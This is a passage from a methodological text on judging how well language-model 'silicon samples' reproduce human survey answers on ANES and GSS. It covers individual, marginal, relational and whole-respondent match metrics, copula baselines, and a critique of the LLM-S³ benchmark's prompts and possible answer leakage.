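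The online appendix to Tyler and Iyengar (2023) compares the ratings some GSS respondents gave Biden and Trump in a short set of questions before the 2020 election with the ratings they gave in the ANES questionnaire afterwards. The average gap between the two candidates' ratings was 4.6 degrees larger the second time. The long political questionnaire may have widened the gap, but so may the presidential debates and the dispute over the result, which both took place between the two surveys.

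The way people took the survey made the clearest difference. When ANES used both face-to-face and online interviews, the party gap was larger online, by 7.9 degrees in 2012 and 8.8 in 2016. Hostility therefore appeared to grow faster than it really did as ANES moved online. To correct for this, Tyler and Iyengar estimated how the face-to-face respondents of 2016 would have answered in 2020. They used data from 1,747 partisans who answered online in both years, and assumed that similar people would have changed in similar ways. By this estimate, the gap grew by 18.9 degrees between 1980 and 2020, about 30% less than the 27.1 degrees in the combined data. Tyler and Iyengar conclude that the remaining growth is real and that researchers should keep using the thermometer.

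The 2024 figures don't show which kind of interview is more accurate, partly because everyone who had been in the study since 2016 answered online, so the two groups differ in more than the type of interview. Good Authority assumes that people soften their negative views when they talk to an interviewer, which is plausible, but people might also exaggerate their hostility online.

The human ratings used to judge a silicon sample depend on whether an interviewer asked the questions. In 2024, people who completed the survey themselves rated the other party at 19 degrees on average, about 7 degrees lower than those who were interviewed. A model that also averaged 19 would match the first group but be too low for the second, so researchers should compare the model with each group separately.

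### The gap between two ratings

Subtracting one of a person's ratings from another removes some of the differences in how people use the scale. Suppose that person i's rating of candidate j is

rᵢⱼ = bᵢ + kᵢfᵢⱼ,

where fᵢⱼ is the person's feeling toward the candidate, bᵢ is how high she tends to rate everyone, and kᵢ is how widely she spreads her ratings. The gap between her ratings of Trump (T) and Harris (H) is then

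rᵢT − rᵢH = kᵢ(fᵢT − fᵢH).

Subtracting one candidate's rating from the other's removes the respondent's general tendency to give high or low ratings, bᵢ. For example, one woman rates Harris at 85 and Trump at 40, and another rates them at 50 and 5. The first woman's rating of Trump is almost as high as the second woman's rating of Harris, but both women rate Harris 45 degrees above Trump. The gap also shows which candidate the retired man in the earlier example prefers, although he dislikes both.

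The gap does not remove kᵢ, so people who use the whole scale still look more partisan than people who stay near the middle. It also does not show how warm the ratings are. A voter who rates the candidates at 95 and 80 has the same gap as the retired man who rates them at 25 and 10. Someone who rates both at 0 has a gap of zero, even if he would much rather see one of them win. Researchers therefore need the two ratings as well as the gap. Bankert and Zingher (2026) found that different measures of affective polarization, including questions about how much social distance people want from the other party's supporters, relate differently to the strength of partisanship.

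The gap between a person's ratings of the two parties varies widely, even among partisans. In the YouGov experiment, the gap averaged 54 degrees among people who had answered the shopping questions, with a standard deviation of about 36. A model that gave every partisan the average gap would miss most of this variation.

The gap can also reveal errors that are missed when each candidate's ratings are examined separately. Suppose one respondent rates Trump at 90 and Harris at 10, and another rates Trump at 10 and Harris at 90. A model predicts that the first respondent rates both candidates at 90 and the second rates both at 10. Each candidate receives one 90 and one 10, so the predicted distribution for each candidate matches the real one. But the real gaps are 80 degrees in opposite directions, and the predicted gaps are both zero.

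## What it means for a model to match a survey

A silicon sample can resemble a human one in four ways. In an individual match, each simulated respondent gives the same answer as the real person behind the profile. In a marginal match, each answer is as common in the silicon sample as it is among people. In a relational match, answers to different questions are related in the same way as they are among people. For example, if people who give money to candidates also tend to attend meetings, the simulated donors do too. In a whole-respondent match, each complete set of answers is as common in the silicon sample as it is among people.

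A model that matched every individual's answer to every question would also match the survey in the other three ways, but a model could match in those three ways and still get individuals wrong. Suppose a researcher shuffled the completed ANES questionnaires among the respondents, so that the profile of a 58-year-old woman in Ohio was paired with the answers of a young man in Texas. The shuffled sample would still match the original perfectly in the other three ways, but many of the individual answers would be wrong.

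### The same answer for each person

The usual measure of individual match is accuracy, the share of respondents whose answer the model gets right. It requires a real person for every simulated one, and such pairs are rarely available, according to *RADIUS* (2026), a proposed set of measures for survey simulation. ANES provides them, because each simulated profile can be based on one respondent's row in the data file. Perfect accuracy is still unrealistic, because people don't always repeat their answers. In *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, Bang, Kim and Min (2026) looked at Americans who answered the same policy questions twice, ten days apart, and found that in 8.1% of cases the second answer was on the other side of the scale's midpoint.

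Accuracy is misleading for rare acts. If 12 of 100 people attended a political meeting, the majority baseline of "no" for everyone is right 88% of the time but identifies none of the attenders. Picking 12 people at random matches the marginal distribution exactly but gives no information about who went. On average, it classifies 12 × 0.12 = 1.44 attenders and 88 × 0.88 = 77.44 non-attenders correctly, so its accuracy is about 79%. A hypothetical model that predicts 24 attenders, 8 of them correctly, is also right about 72 of the 88 people who stayed away, so its accuracy is 80%. This is lower than the majority baseline's accuracy, although only this model's predictions help identify who attended.

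Two other measures correct for this. Balanced accuracy, as scikit-learn's *balanced_accuracy_score* defines it, is the average of the recall for each answer. Recall is the share of people who gave an answer for whom the model predicted it. Macro-F1 also takes false alarms into account. For each answer, the F1 score is

F1 = 2c / (p + a),

where p is the number of people for whom the model predicts that answer, a is the number who gave it, and c is the number in both groups. Macro-F1 is the average of these scores over all the possible answers.

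| Method | Predicted attenders | Attenders found | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "No" for everyone | 0 | 0 | 88% | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| 12 people at random | 12 | 1.4 on average | 79% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Invented model | 24 | 8 | 80% | 0.74 | 0.66 |

*A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (Opitz, 2024) shows that guessing among n possible answers gives a balanced accuracy of 1/n on average, even if the guesser favors some answers. A model that scores 0.50 on a yes-or-no question therefore does no better than chance. Macro-F1 is harder to compare across surveys because it changes with how common each answer is. Researchers also use the name for two formulas. One averages the F1 scores, as above, and gives the invented model 0.66. The other averages precision and recall over the answers and then combines the two averages, which gives 0.69. Opitz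 reports that the two formulas can differ by as much as 0.5.

Both measures can be noisy for rare acts. With 12 attenders in the sample, correctly identifying one more raises balanced accuracy by about 4 points. A high score also doesn't guarantee a good marginal match, since the invented model predicts twice as many people at meetings as the survey found.

The majority baseline doesn't use the profile, so beating it is a modest achievement. A stronger baseline predicts the most common answer among other real people with the same traits. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) compared four models with this baseline on ten attitude questions from the GSS. The strongest model was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. The baseline was right 58.9% of the time, and no model did better. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method that predicts answers from the same traits, reached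 62.2%.

### The same distribution of answers

Models rarely predict a rating on a 0-to-100 thermometer exactly, so average error in degrees is more useful than accuracy. In the earlier sample, split evenly between ratings of 0 and 100, a model that predicts 50 for everyone is always off by 50 degrees. A second model that predicts 0 for a random half and 100 for the rest is exactly right half the time and off by 100 degrees the other half, so its average error is also 50 degrees.

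All three samples have a mean of 50, but only the second model reproduces the human distribution. The first model's ratings have a standard deviation of 0 instead of 50, yet its mean squared error is lower, at 2,500 against 5,000. Measures based on squared error therefore tend to favor models whose ratings stay close to the middle. Such ratings vary too little, a fault that Bisbee and colleagues (2024) found in simulated answers.

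A common measure of marginal match is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If pₐ is the share of people who give answer a, qₐ the share of simulated respondents who do, and mₐ the average of the two, it is

D = ½ Σ pₐ log₂(pₐ/mₐ) + ½ Σ qₐ log₂(qₐ/mₐ).

The score is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no answer in common. A sample in which everyone answers 50 therefore gets the worst possible score against a sample split between 0 and 100. But a model that always answered 51 would get the same score against a sample in which everyone answered 50, because the formula doesn't include how far apart the answers are. The earth mover's distance measures this as the average number of degrees by which ratings must move to turn one distribution into the other, which is 50 in the first case and 1 in the second. It suits thermometers better because people favor round numbers, and a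 model may produce 72 where they say 70.

A small divergence can also be misleading for rare acts. If 12% of people attended a meeting and the model predicts that nobody did, the divergence is only 0.06. Some researchers report its square root, the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0.25 here. Anyone comparing two studies has to check which measure each used.

The GSS test shows how much marginal and individual match can differ in real data. When Chen and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 for a probability for each possible answer, the average divergence from the human distribution was 0.017, close to a perfect match. With the most likely answer as its prediction, the model's accuracy for individuals was 58.9%, the same as the lookup's.

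### The same relations between questions

Suppose 12 of 100 people attended a meeting, 12 gave money to a candidate, and 9 did both. The correlation between the two acts is then 0.72. A method that picks 12 people at random for each act gets both marginal distributions right, but only one or two people will be picked for both, and the correlation will be about 0.

To compare all pairs of questions at once, Bang and colleagues use the correlation error

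E = √ Σ (rⱼₖ − hⱼₖ)²,

where rⱼₖ is the correlation between questions j and k in the silicon sample, hⱼₖ is the same correlation among people, and the sum runs over every pair. They simulated respondents to three US surveys with models from three families, giving each model the person's age, gender, race, education, party and ideology. The simulated opinions were too orderly. Answers on unrelated issues, such as climate policy and veterans' health care, were 1.6 to 4.6 times as correlated as among people. Party identification explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation in answers. The largest excess came from the most advanced model, OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol, although they tested it on only one of the surveys and with little reasoning.

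Correcting the marginal distributions did little to weaken the model's overly strong correlations between unrelated issues. On one survey, Bang and colleagues adjusted the answers of Google's Gemma-4-26B until every question matched the human distribution. The correlations fell only from 2.8 to 2.4 times the human level.

A low correlation error can also be misleading. If a model exaggerates the correlations, adding random noise to its answers lowers them and brings them closer to the human ones. Several popular remedies, such as raising the model's temperature (a setting that makes its output more random), work mainly this way. With these remedies, the respondents simulated by Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B were only 33% to 59% as consistent between two askings as the human respondents, who were interviewed twice, ten days apart. Correlation error therefore needs to be reported with a measure of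 consistency.

Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, also found that a model can match the marginal distributions better without better matching the correlations between answers. They simulated ten groups, such as Germans and conservatives, on 193 questions from the World Values Survey. A model further trained on posts by members of each group came closer to the marginal distributions than one that was only prompted to represent the group, but it did slightly worse on the correlations. Neither model came close to the human correlations.

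### Algorithmic fidelity

Lisa Argyle and colleagues introduced silicon samples in 2023, using GPT-3 and profiles from the ANES. They also proposed a broader standard called algorithmic fidelity and set four criteria for it. Algorithmic fidelity is the degree to which relationships between ideas, attitudes and social contexts in a model mirror those in different groups of people.

| Criterion | What it requires | Kind of match |
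|---|---|---|
| Social science Turing test | People cannot tell the model's answers from human ones | None of the four; single answers must look human, but their mix may be wrong |
| Backward continuity | People can infer key traits in the profile from the answer | Relational, between profile and answer |
| Forward continuity | The answer follows naturally from the prompt in form, tone and content | None of the four; it makes the answers usable |
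| Pattern correspondence | The answers show the same relationships between ideas, demographics and behavior as human data | Relational |

Backward continuity requires only that an answer fit the profile, so a caricature may pass more easily than a realistic respondent. If every simulated Republican sounds like a party spokesman, readers will easily guess the party, but Bang and colleagues count this exaggeration as an error.

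None of the criteria requires the model to give the same answer as each individual respondent. Argyle and colleagues say they don't expect this, because the model's answers are drawn at random from a set of probabilities. They do report how often the model agreed with individual respondents on vote choice. They set no numerical thresholds for the criteria, and recommend looking for repeated support across data sets, measures and groups.

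The most demanding test of pattern correspondence in "Out of One, Many" used 12 items from the 2016 ANES. The prompt contained a person's real answers to 11 of them, and GPT-3 supplied the twelfth. The test therefore measured relationships between real answers and a single simulated one. This suits a researcher who wants to fill one gap in a questionnaire, but it doesn't show whether a model can produce a whole questionnaire whose answers fit together.

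### Whole respondents

A model's sample can match a survey's marginal distributions and correlations and still consist largely of respondents whose combinations of answers nobody in the survey gave. Suppose that in a survey of 100 people, 25 have done nothing political, 25 have attended a meeting and given money, 25 have attended a meeting and argued about politics, and 25 have given money and argued. Half of the sample has done each act, and the correlation between any two acts is zero. A model that tosses a coin for each act reproduces these rates and correlations, but half of its respondents will have done exactly one act or all three, which nobody in the human sample did.

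Yusuke Kumagae and Masahiro Kaneko developed a measure for such failures and applied it to the 2024 ANES in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (Kumagae and Kaneko, 2026). They treat each person's answers as a point and measure how far apart two people are. If both answered M questions, the distance between respondents u and v is

d(u, v) = (d₁ + d₂ + … + d_M) / M.

For a rating or an ordered set of answers, each dₘ is the difference between the two answers divided by the length of the scale. For unordered answers, dₘ is 0 if the two answers match and 1 if they differ. Suppose two people rate Trump at 85 and 60, voted for the same candidate and belong to different religions. Their distance on these three questions is (0.25 + 0 + 1) / 3, or about 0.42.

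The next step is to find the nearest simulated respondent for each real one. Some real respondents have a close counterpart and others don't. Kumagae and Kaneko take the 95th percentile of these distances, the distance within which 95% of real respondents have a simulated neighbor. This puts the emphasis on people whom the silicon sample covers badly, without letting one very unusual person decide the result. They then divide by the same figure for the nearest other human:

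respondent coverage gap = (95th percentile of distances from humans to the nearest simulated respondent) / (95th percentile of distances from humans to the nearest other human).

If 95% of people have another person within 0.20 and a simulated respondent within 0.25, the gap is 0.25/0.20, or 1.25. A value of 1 means the silicon sample covers people as well as another human sample of the same size would. Copying the real respondents exactly would give 0. That isn't the aim, because a second survey would interview different people.

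The off-support ratio has the same denominator as the coverage gap, but its numerator uses the distance from each simulated respondent to the nearest human, rather than from each human to the nearest simulated respondent. A value above 1 means that some simulated respondents are unlike anyone in the human sample. If the value is below 1 and the coverage gap is above 1, the simulated respondents cluster around typical people and leave others uncovered.

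### Six models on the 2024 ANES

Kumagae and Kaneko drew 100 questions at random from 149 in the ANES cumulative file, after removing administrative, demographic and geographic items. They sorted 5,453 respondents into 603 overlapping groups of at least 100 people. The people in a group shared up to eight traits, from a list that included age, race, income, religion, party and ideology. Each of six models simulated 100 respondents per group from a profile containing only the shared traits. The model answered the 100 questions one at a time, and each prompt included up to three of its earlier answers for that respondent. This took about six million prompts per model.

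Three simple statistical methods that use no language model serve as baselines for the models. Independent sampling draws each answer from the human marginal distribution for that question, ignoring the answers to other questions. A latent class model divides each group into two types of respondent and samples answers independently within each type. A Gaussian copula also reproduces the correlations between questions.

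A copula is a way of joining separate distributions into one. The Gaussian version first ranks people's answers to each question, turns the ranks into scores on a bell curve and estimates the correlations between these scores. To create a respondent, it draws a set of scores z₁ to z₁₀₀ with those correlations and converts each one back into an answer:

uₘ = Fₘ⁻¹(Φ(zₘ)).

Φ turns the score into a percentile, and Fₘ⁻¹ gives the answer at that percentile of the human distribution. For example, if 12% of people attended a meeting, every score above the 88th percentile becomes a "yes". The method uses no information about what the questions mean. It even ranks answers that have no order, such as religions, by their code numbers.

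| ANES results | Coverage gap | Gap after correcting marginal distributions | Off-support ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.4-nano (OpenAI) | 1.370 | 1.232 | 1.173 |
| gemini-3.1-flash-lite (Google) | 1.353 | 1.178 | 0.838 |
| Qwen3.5-9B (Alibaba) | 1.347 | 1.217 | 1.213 |
| gpt-oss-20b (OpenAI) | 1.346 | 1.202 | 1.144 |
| gemma-4-12B (Google) | 1.332 | 1.194 | 0.942 |
| Llama-3.3-70B (Meta) | 1.277 | 1.198 | 0.853 |
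| Independent sampling | 1.250 | – | 1.078 |
| Latent class model | 1.143 | – | 0.950 |
| Gaussian copula | 1.091 | – | 0.976 |
| Another human sample | 1.000 | – | 1.002 |

Every model covered the respondents worse than independent sampling did, and the differences are statistically significant. Three models (gpt-5.4-nano, Qwen3.5-9B and gpt-oss-20b) produced respondents unlike anyone in the survey, while the other three stayed too close to typical people.

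Part of the problem was that the models' marginal distributions were wrong. When Kumagae and Kaneko adjusted the models' answers to match the human distribution for each question, all six models improved and did better than independent sampling. The marginal distributions were then the same, so the models must have learned something about which answers go together, though less than the copula captured.

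Measures based on single questions can rank the models differently. Llama-3.3-70B had the smallest coverage gap of the six, yet its average Jensen–Shannon distance from the human marginal distributions was 0.45, compared with 0.34 for Qwen3.5-9B. The correlation score that Williams and colleagues use did not detect the failure of independent sampling. On ANES, independent sampling scored 0.999 out of 1, the same as one half of the human data scored against the other. The score is still suitable for comparing groups, but it depends only on each group's average answers, so shuffling the answers among the group's members leaves it unchanged.

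The main result also depends on the choice of the 95th percentile. At the median, gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Llama-3.3-70B had smaller gaps than independent sampling, so they represent fairly typical respondents better than the main result suggests and do worst with unusual ones. Because the coverage gap gives all 100 questions equal weight, a model could have a large gap and still predict turnout or ratings of Trump well.

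### Stronger models and fuller prompts

The six models were mostly small and cheap, and they ran with as little reasoning as their settings allowed, so Kumagae and Kaneko repeated the test with other settings on 37 of the ANES groups. On these groups, independent sampling had a gap of 1.266 and the copula 1.086. The larger gpt-5.4 had a gap of 1.262, compared with 1.390 for gpt-5.4-nano, and Google's gemini-3.1-pro-preview had a gap of 1.250, compared with 1.356 for flash-lite. Both gpt-5.4 and gemini-3.1-pro-preview did about as well as independent sampling, but their simulated respondents were even more concentrated around typical people.

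More reasoning narrowed the gap for gpt-5.4-nano, from 1.390 without reasoning to 1.280 with a little and 1.253 with a lot. It didn't help gpt-oss-20b, whose gap was 1.338 at both the lowest and the highest setting. Changing the temperature made hardly any difference.

With 100 simulated respondents per group, Llama-3.3-70B achieved the smallest gap of any language model when the prompt included all of a simulated respondent's earlier answers instead of at most three. Its gap fell from 1.274 to 1.156, well below independent sampling and close to the latent class model's 1.149. The other five models also improved, and only gpt-5.4-nano remained significantly worse than independent sampling. This weakens the main result considerably. A model given only three of as many as 99 earlier answers has little chance of keeping a respondent's answers consistent, so some of the failure comes from the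 prompt. Kumagae and Kaneko did not test the stronger models with full histories or with more reasoning, which might improve the results. Still, no model matched the copula in any setting they tried.

Producing more simulated respondents also narrows the gap, because a larger set is more likely to include someone close to any given person. With 10,000 per group instead of 100, the three models tested at that size still had gaps of 1.146 to 1.167, compared with 1.080 for independent sampling. Missing answers also explain some of the gap. People left 6% of the ANES questions unanswered and the models left hardly any, which makes people look closer to each other than to the simulated respondents. Removing simulated answers to imitate this lowered the models' gaps by 0.03 to 0.05, but all six models still did worse than independent sampling.

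### What the baselines had to work with

The comparison is uneven because Kumagae and Kaneko fitted the statistical methods to the same respondents they tested them on. The copula had people's actual answers to all 100 questions, while the language models had a profile of up to eight traits. Kumagae and Kaneko describe the statistical methods as reference points, not direct competitors.

To see how much testing on the same people mattered, the researchers took the 196 groups with at least 200 members, fitted the methods to 100 people in each and tested them on 100 others. The gap for independent sampling rose only from 1.263 to 1.272, almost the same as Llama-3.3-70B's 1.273. The other models had gaps of 1.310 to 1.354. The copula's gap fell slightly, from 1.120 to 1.109, probably because of how the researchers filled in missing answers. Testing on the same people therefore explains very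 little of the copula's lead.

In *Plausible but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) gave 37 models profiles of employees from a Lithuanian workplace survey and scored the simulated answers on six aspects, including distributions, correlations and group differences. The best model scored 0.81. A statistical model (a copula) fitted only to other employees' data scored 0.82, and the real answers of the people being simulated scored 0.89.

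In both studies, however, the copula needed other people's answers to the same questions. It cannot simulate answers to a question that nobody has answered, which is where researchers most want to use a silicon sample. If a researcher already has a hundred completed questionnaires from a group, the ANES results suggest that a copula will extend them better than the language models tested so far. If the researcher has none, a language model may be the only way to simulate the group, but there are then no human answers from which to calculate the model's coverage gap.

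## The LLM-S³ test of participation and candidate ratings

In *Large Language Models as Virtual Survey Respondents*, Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2025) tested models specifically on participation and candidate ratings, whereas Kumagae and Kaneko's measure covers 100 questions at once. Their benchmark, LLM-S³, draws on eleven public datasets, including one from ANES and others on subjects such as household energy use and young people's taste in films.

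The ANES part has six targets. Three are acts from the participation battery: attending a political meeting, posting about politics online, and giving money to an organization concerned with a political or social issue. The other three are thermometer ratings of Barack Obama, Joe Biden and Donald Trump.

### What the models had to predict

In this kind of task, which Zhao and colleagues call partial attribute simulation, the model receives some facts about a real person and has to supply a missing one. They also had models generate whole populations of respondents, but not for ANES. They tested four models: OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo, and the 8-billion-parameter versions of Meta's LLaMA 3.0 and 3.1, which are much smaller.

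The benchmark scores participation and candidate ratings differently. For acts of participation, the model answers yes or no, and the score is its accuracy for individual respondents. For candidate ratings, the model gives a number from 0 to 100, and the score compares only the overall distribution of its ratings with that of the human ratings, so it does not measure whether the model matches individual respondents.

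The profile gives the respondent's age, income, home ownership, vote intention and participation score (a count of political acts). It also includes other acts from the battery and ratings of other politicians. The listed inputs omit party, ideology, race, sex and education, although the survey asked about all of them. Some of these help predict participation. The Survey Center on American Life (2020) reported that 17% of Democrats had protested, joined a rally or campaigned, compared with 8% of Republicans, and that education was strongly correlated with joining a protest.

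The benchmark uses vote intention only as an input, so it does not test whether a model can predict turnout, even though turnout is one of the behaviors researchers most often use ANES to study.

### Which ANES survey it used

Zhao and colleagues label their dataset "American National Election Studies" and give the year as 2020. Its details match the ETS, the opt-in survey of April 2020, though most readers would take the label to mean the Time Series Study. The dataset has 3,080 cases, the same number as the ETS, while the Time Series Study had 8,280 interviews before the election. Its variable names, such as *fttrump1* and *moneyorg*, appear in the ETS questionnaire, while ANES (2021) used codes such as V200002 for the Time Series Study.

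The prompt also describes the survey in sentences that ANES wrote for the ETS web page, including a list of topics that runs from #MeToo to the coronavirus pandemic. The paper's list of datasets summarizes the survey with a phrase from the ETS consent screen, "views on certain social and political issues".

The results therefore concern members of opt-in panels, not the electorate.

Using the ETS also makes the profiles harder to build. The ETS was a survey for trying out questions, so ANES randomly gave respondents one of three versions of the income question and, separately, one of two versions of the question about their home. A researcher who used only one version of each would have both answers for about one respondent in six, or roughly 510 people. Combining the versions keeps everyone but treats differently worded questions as the same. For example, one version asks about family income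 in 2019, and another asks about the past 12 months.

### The published prompt

Zhao and colleagues print one complete ANES prompt, for rating the Supreme Court justice Clarence Thomas, and describe it as representative. Their results cover three other people.

The prompt describes the survey and then profiles a 40-year-old homeowner with an income between $5,000 and $9,999. He intends to vote for a candidate the prompt doesn't name, and his participation score is 0. The prompt then lists six political acts and states that he has done none of them. It also gives his ratings of six politicians, with Mike Pence and Andrew Yang at 15 and Nancy Pelosi, Marco Rubio, Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Nikki Haley at 0.

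The prompt asks the model to act as a sociologist and political scientist and work out how someone else would answer, whereas many silicon samples tell the model that it is the respondent. The model must reply with only a single number and cannot decline to answer. ETS respondents could leave the box empty if they didn't recognize a name, as some presumably did for Thomas.

This is the zero-shot version, which has no worked examples. The few-shot version adds five, each giving another respondent's profile and the correct answer. In the example that Zhao and colleagues print in full, a 69-year-old homeowner who probably would not vote rates Pence, Yang, Anthony Fauci, Biden and Trump all at 60, and the correct answer for the remaining person is also 60. A model could learn from this example just to copy the other ratings.

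The prompt also describes the scale differently from ANES. It calls a rating of 60 "neutral" and places it in a range from 40 to 60, while ANES told respondents that ratings above 50 meant they felt favorable and warm. The answer instructions then give 62 as an example of a slightly warm rating and repeat it at the end. This might pull the model's answers toward 62, which very few people choose.

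The prompt also omits the full date, giving only the year 2020, so the model cannot know that respondents answered in April, before the summer's protests and the election campaign. Zhao and colleagues' results suggest that such details can matter. When they added a phrase about the relevant policies and year to four GSS questions on government spending, LLaMA 3.1's accuracy rose by between 7% and 24% in relative terms.

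### Accuracy on the three acts

Each cell in the table lists the accuracy without examples, then the accuracy with five examples. All figures are averages over three runs.

| Act | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | LLaMA 3.0 | LLaMA 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attended a meeting | 0.790 / 0.800 | 0.844 / 0.835 | 0.831 / 0.780 | 0.762 / 0.739 |
| Posted online | 0.743 / 0.733 | 0.807 / 0.806 | 0.712 / 0.713 | 0.698 / 0.679 |
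| Gave to an organization | 0.823 / 0.805 | 0.857 / 0.824 | 0.805 / 0.812 | 0.798 / 0.789 |

GPT-4 Turbo was the most accurate on every act. Examples lowered accuracy in nine of the twelve comparisons, though often by very little. The choice of examples may be part of the reason. In a travel survey, Zhao and colleagues found that a model gave one answer 82% of the time when all the examples showed it, and 58% of the time when none did. They responded by balancing the examples, but balanced examples make a rare act look common, and a model may then answer "yes" too often.

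Some of the differences between models are smaller than the variation between runs. GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy on meetings, without examples, had a standard deviation of 6.5 percentage points. If each run had covered all 3,080 people and the model's errors were independent, the standard deviation would have been less than one point. Either each run covered far fewer people, or something other than independent errors added to the variation. The paper gives 3,080 as the size of the original data file, which may differ from the number of people simulated.

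An accuracy of 84% is far above the benchmark's point of comparison, random choice, which is right half the time on a yes-or-no question. But the majority baseline does much better than random choice for rare acts.

Random choice can also be a misleading baseline for another dataset in LLM-S³, a survey of employees in which 59.7% of respondents reported the lowest of five levels of stress. LLaMA 3.1 predicted the right level for 16.7% of respondents, slightly below the 20% expected from random choice. Zhao and colleagues conclude that stress has little to do with the facts in the profile. They may be right, but a program that always gave the lowest level would have been correct more than three times as often as the model.

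For ANES, Zhao and colleagues do not report what share of respondents had done each act, but their accuracy figures show how common the acts would have to be for a model to beat the baseline. If a share b of the sample has done an act, and b is below one half, answering "no" for everyone is right for 1 − b. A model with accuracy A therefore does better only if

b > 1 − A.

GPT-4 Turbo without examples beats the baseline if more than 15.6% of the sample had attended a meeting, more than 19.3% had posted online and more than 14.3% had given money to an organization. LLaMA 3.1 beats it only if more than 30.2% had posted online.

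Posting is probably the easiest of these thresholds to pass, since it takes little effort. Meeting attendance is less certain to pass its threshold. The Survey Center on American Life cites a 2017 Pew survey in which 15% of Americans had attended a rally, protest or political meeting. If at most 15% had attended a meeting, the baseline would be right at least 85% of the time, slightly more often than GPT-4 Turbo. But the ETS question counts any meeting about political or social concerns. Panel members may also be more politically active than other people, so the baseline could be right less often in this sample.

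A model that scores below the baseline may still have learned something about who takes part. Balanced accuracy would show whether it has, but the paper does not report it.

The yes-or-no format also makes the ANES scores hard to compare with scores on other surveys. GPT-4 Turbo averaged 84% on the three ANES acts but only 22% on the employee survey, where every question had five possible answers. *SocioBench*, a benchmark based on more than 480,000 respondents to the International Social Survey Programme, reports accuracies of 30% to 40% for individuals, but many of that survey's questions also offer four or five answers. The higher ANES scores therefore don't show that models are better at predicting political participation than jobs or social attitudes.

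### A count that can give away the answer

The participation score is a more serious problem because it may reveal the answer. Suppose the model has to predict whether a woman attended a meeting, and her profile gives her participation score as 0. If attending meetings counts toward the score, the answer must be "no", and the model can get it right without knowing anything about women her age, homeowners or politics.

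A score above 0 can also settle the answer, because the profile lists other acts. Let C be the participation score, s the number of other listed acts that the person has done, and t the target, which is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". The published prompt lists six acts. If the score counts only those six, then

t = C − s,

and the model can always find the answer by subtraction. The ETS battery has two further acts, giving money to a candidate or party and getting into a political argument. If the score counts all eight, then

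C − s = t + u,

where u is the number of those two unlisted acts that the person has done. A difference of 0 still means "no" and a difference of 3 means "yes". Only 1 or 2 leaves the answer open.

An invented respondent has a score of 2, joined a march and wore a campaign button. Those two acts account for his whole score, so he didn't attend a meeting, whether the score covers six acts or eight. Another invented respondent has a score of 3, posted online and tried to persuade someone to vote. She must have attended a meeting if the score covers six acts, but if it covers eight, her third act may have been having an argument.

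The paper's list of attributes indicates that the participation score stayed in the prompt. The list underlines the target attributes, which the model cannot see when it has to predict them, and the score is not underlined. This evidence is not quite conclusive, because the only ANES prompt in the paper is for a rating, where the score does no such harm. Zhao and colleagues could have removed the score from the prompts for acts without saying so.

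The results are also puzzling. If the models were given the score, a careful reader could have answered correctly for everyone with a score of 0 and for many others, so an accuracy of 84% would be low. The models may have failed to use the score, as older models often do when a task needs several steps of reasoning but they are told to answer immediately, or they may not have been given it. We can't tell which from the accuracy figures.

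If the models did use it, their accuracy overstates what they knew about the remaining people. Suppose that half of the sample had a score of 0, and that GPT-4 Turbo correctly answered "no" for all of them. To reach 84.4% on meetings overall, it would need to be right for only

(0.844 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.688,

or about 69%, of the people who had done something.

Removing the score would stop this leakage, but the task would still be easier than the problem Zhao and colleagues use to motivate it, in which a government agency has residents' age, income and occupation on file but not their opinions. According to the paper, the method "relies solely on the demographic data" that such an organization already has. But the ANES profiles record whether a respondent marched, wore a campaign button or tried to persuade voters, so an agency with these profiles would already have most of what a political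 survey collects. A test of the agency's problem would also have to remove the other acts and the ratings.

### How the rating score works

For the ratings, the table again gives the score without examples, then with five. Higher is better.

| Rating of | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | LLaMA 3.0 | LLaMA 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obama | 0.597 / 0.621 | 0.589 / 0.550 | 0.475 / 0.463 | 0.466 / 0.482 |
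| Biden | 0.579 / 0.567 | 0.538 / 0.569 | 0.491 / 0.465 | 0.482 / 0.453 |
| Trump | 0.544 / 0.483 | 0.546 / 0.519 | 0.497 / 0.465 | 0.482 / 0.470 |

These scores are not accuracies, and a score of 0.621 does not mean that the model was right for 62% of respondents. They come from the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one distribution differs from another. The first step is to divide the ratings into bands. If Pᵢ is the share of the model's ratings that fall in band i and Qᵢ is the share of human ratings in that band, the divergence is

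D = Σ Pᵢ ln(Pᵢ/Qᵢ).

It is 0 when the distributions are identical and has no upper limit. Zhao and colleagues convert it into a score between 0 and 1:

S = ln(1 + 1/D) / (1 + ln(1 + 1/D)).

To recover the divergence from a published score, first compute L = S/(1 − S). Then

D = 1 / (eᴸ − 1).

Given examples, GPT-3.5 Turbo scores 0.621 for Obama (L = 1.64, D ≈ 0.24) and 0.483 for Trump (L = 0.93, D ≈ 0.65).

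These numbers are easier to interpret if we imagine a simple kind of error, in which a model never gives some of the ratings that people gave but reproduces all the others in the right proportions. If the ratings it does give account for a share q of the human answers, then each Pᵢ is Qᵢ/q and the divergence is −ln q. A divergence of 0.24 corresponds to q = 0.79, so a model could get the Obama score while leaving out the answers of 21% of the sample. A divergence of 0.65 corresponds to q = 0.52, or leaving out almost half. The real errors surely took other forms as well, but the comparison gives an idea of their size.

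The most extreme case is a model that puts everyone in one band. If 40% of people are actually in that band, the sum reduces to 1 × ln(1/0.4), so D = 0.92 and S = 0.42. When given examples, LLaMA 3.1 scored 0.453 for Biden, which is only slightly better.

The table below applies the score to an invented sample in which 40% of people rate a candidate in the coldest of five equal bands, 8%, 12% and 10% in the next three, and 30% in the warmest.

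| Model's predictions | D | S |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone in the coldest band | 0.92 | 0.42 |
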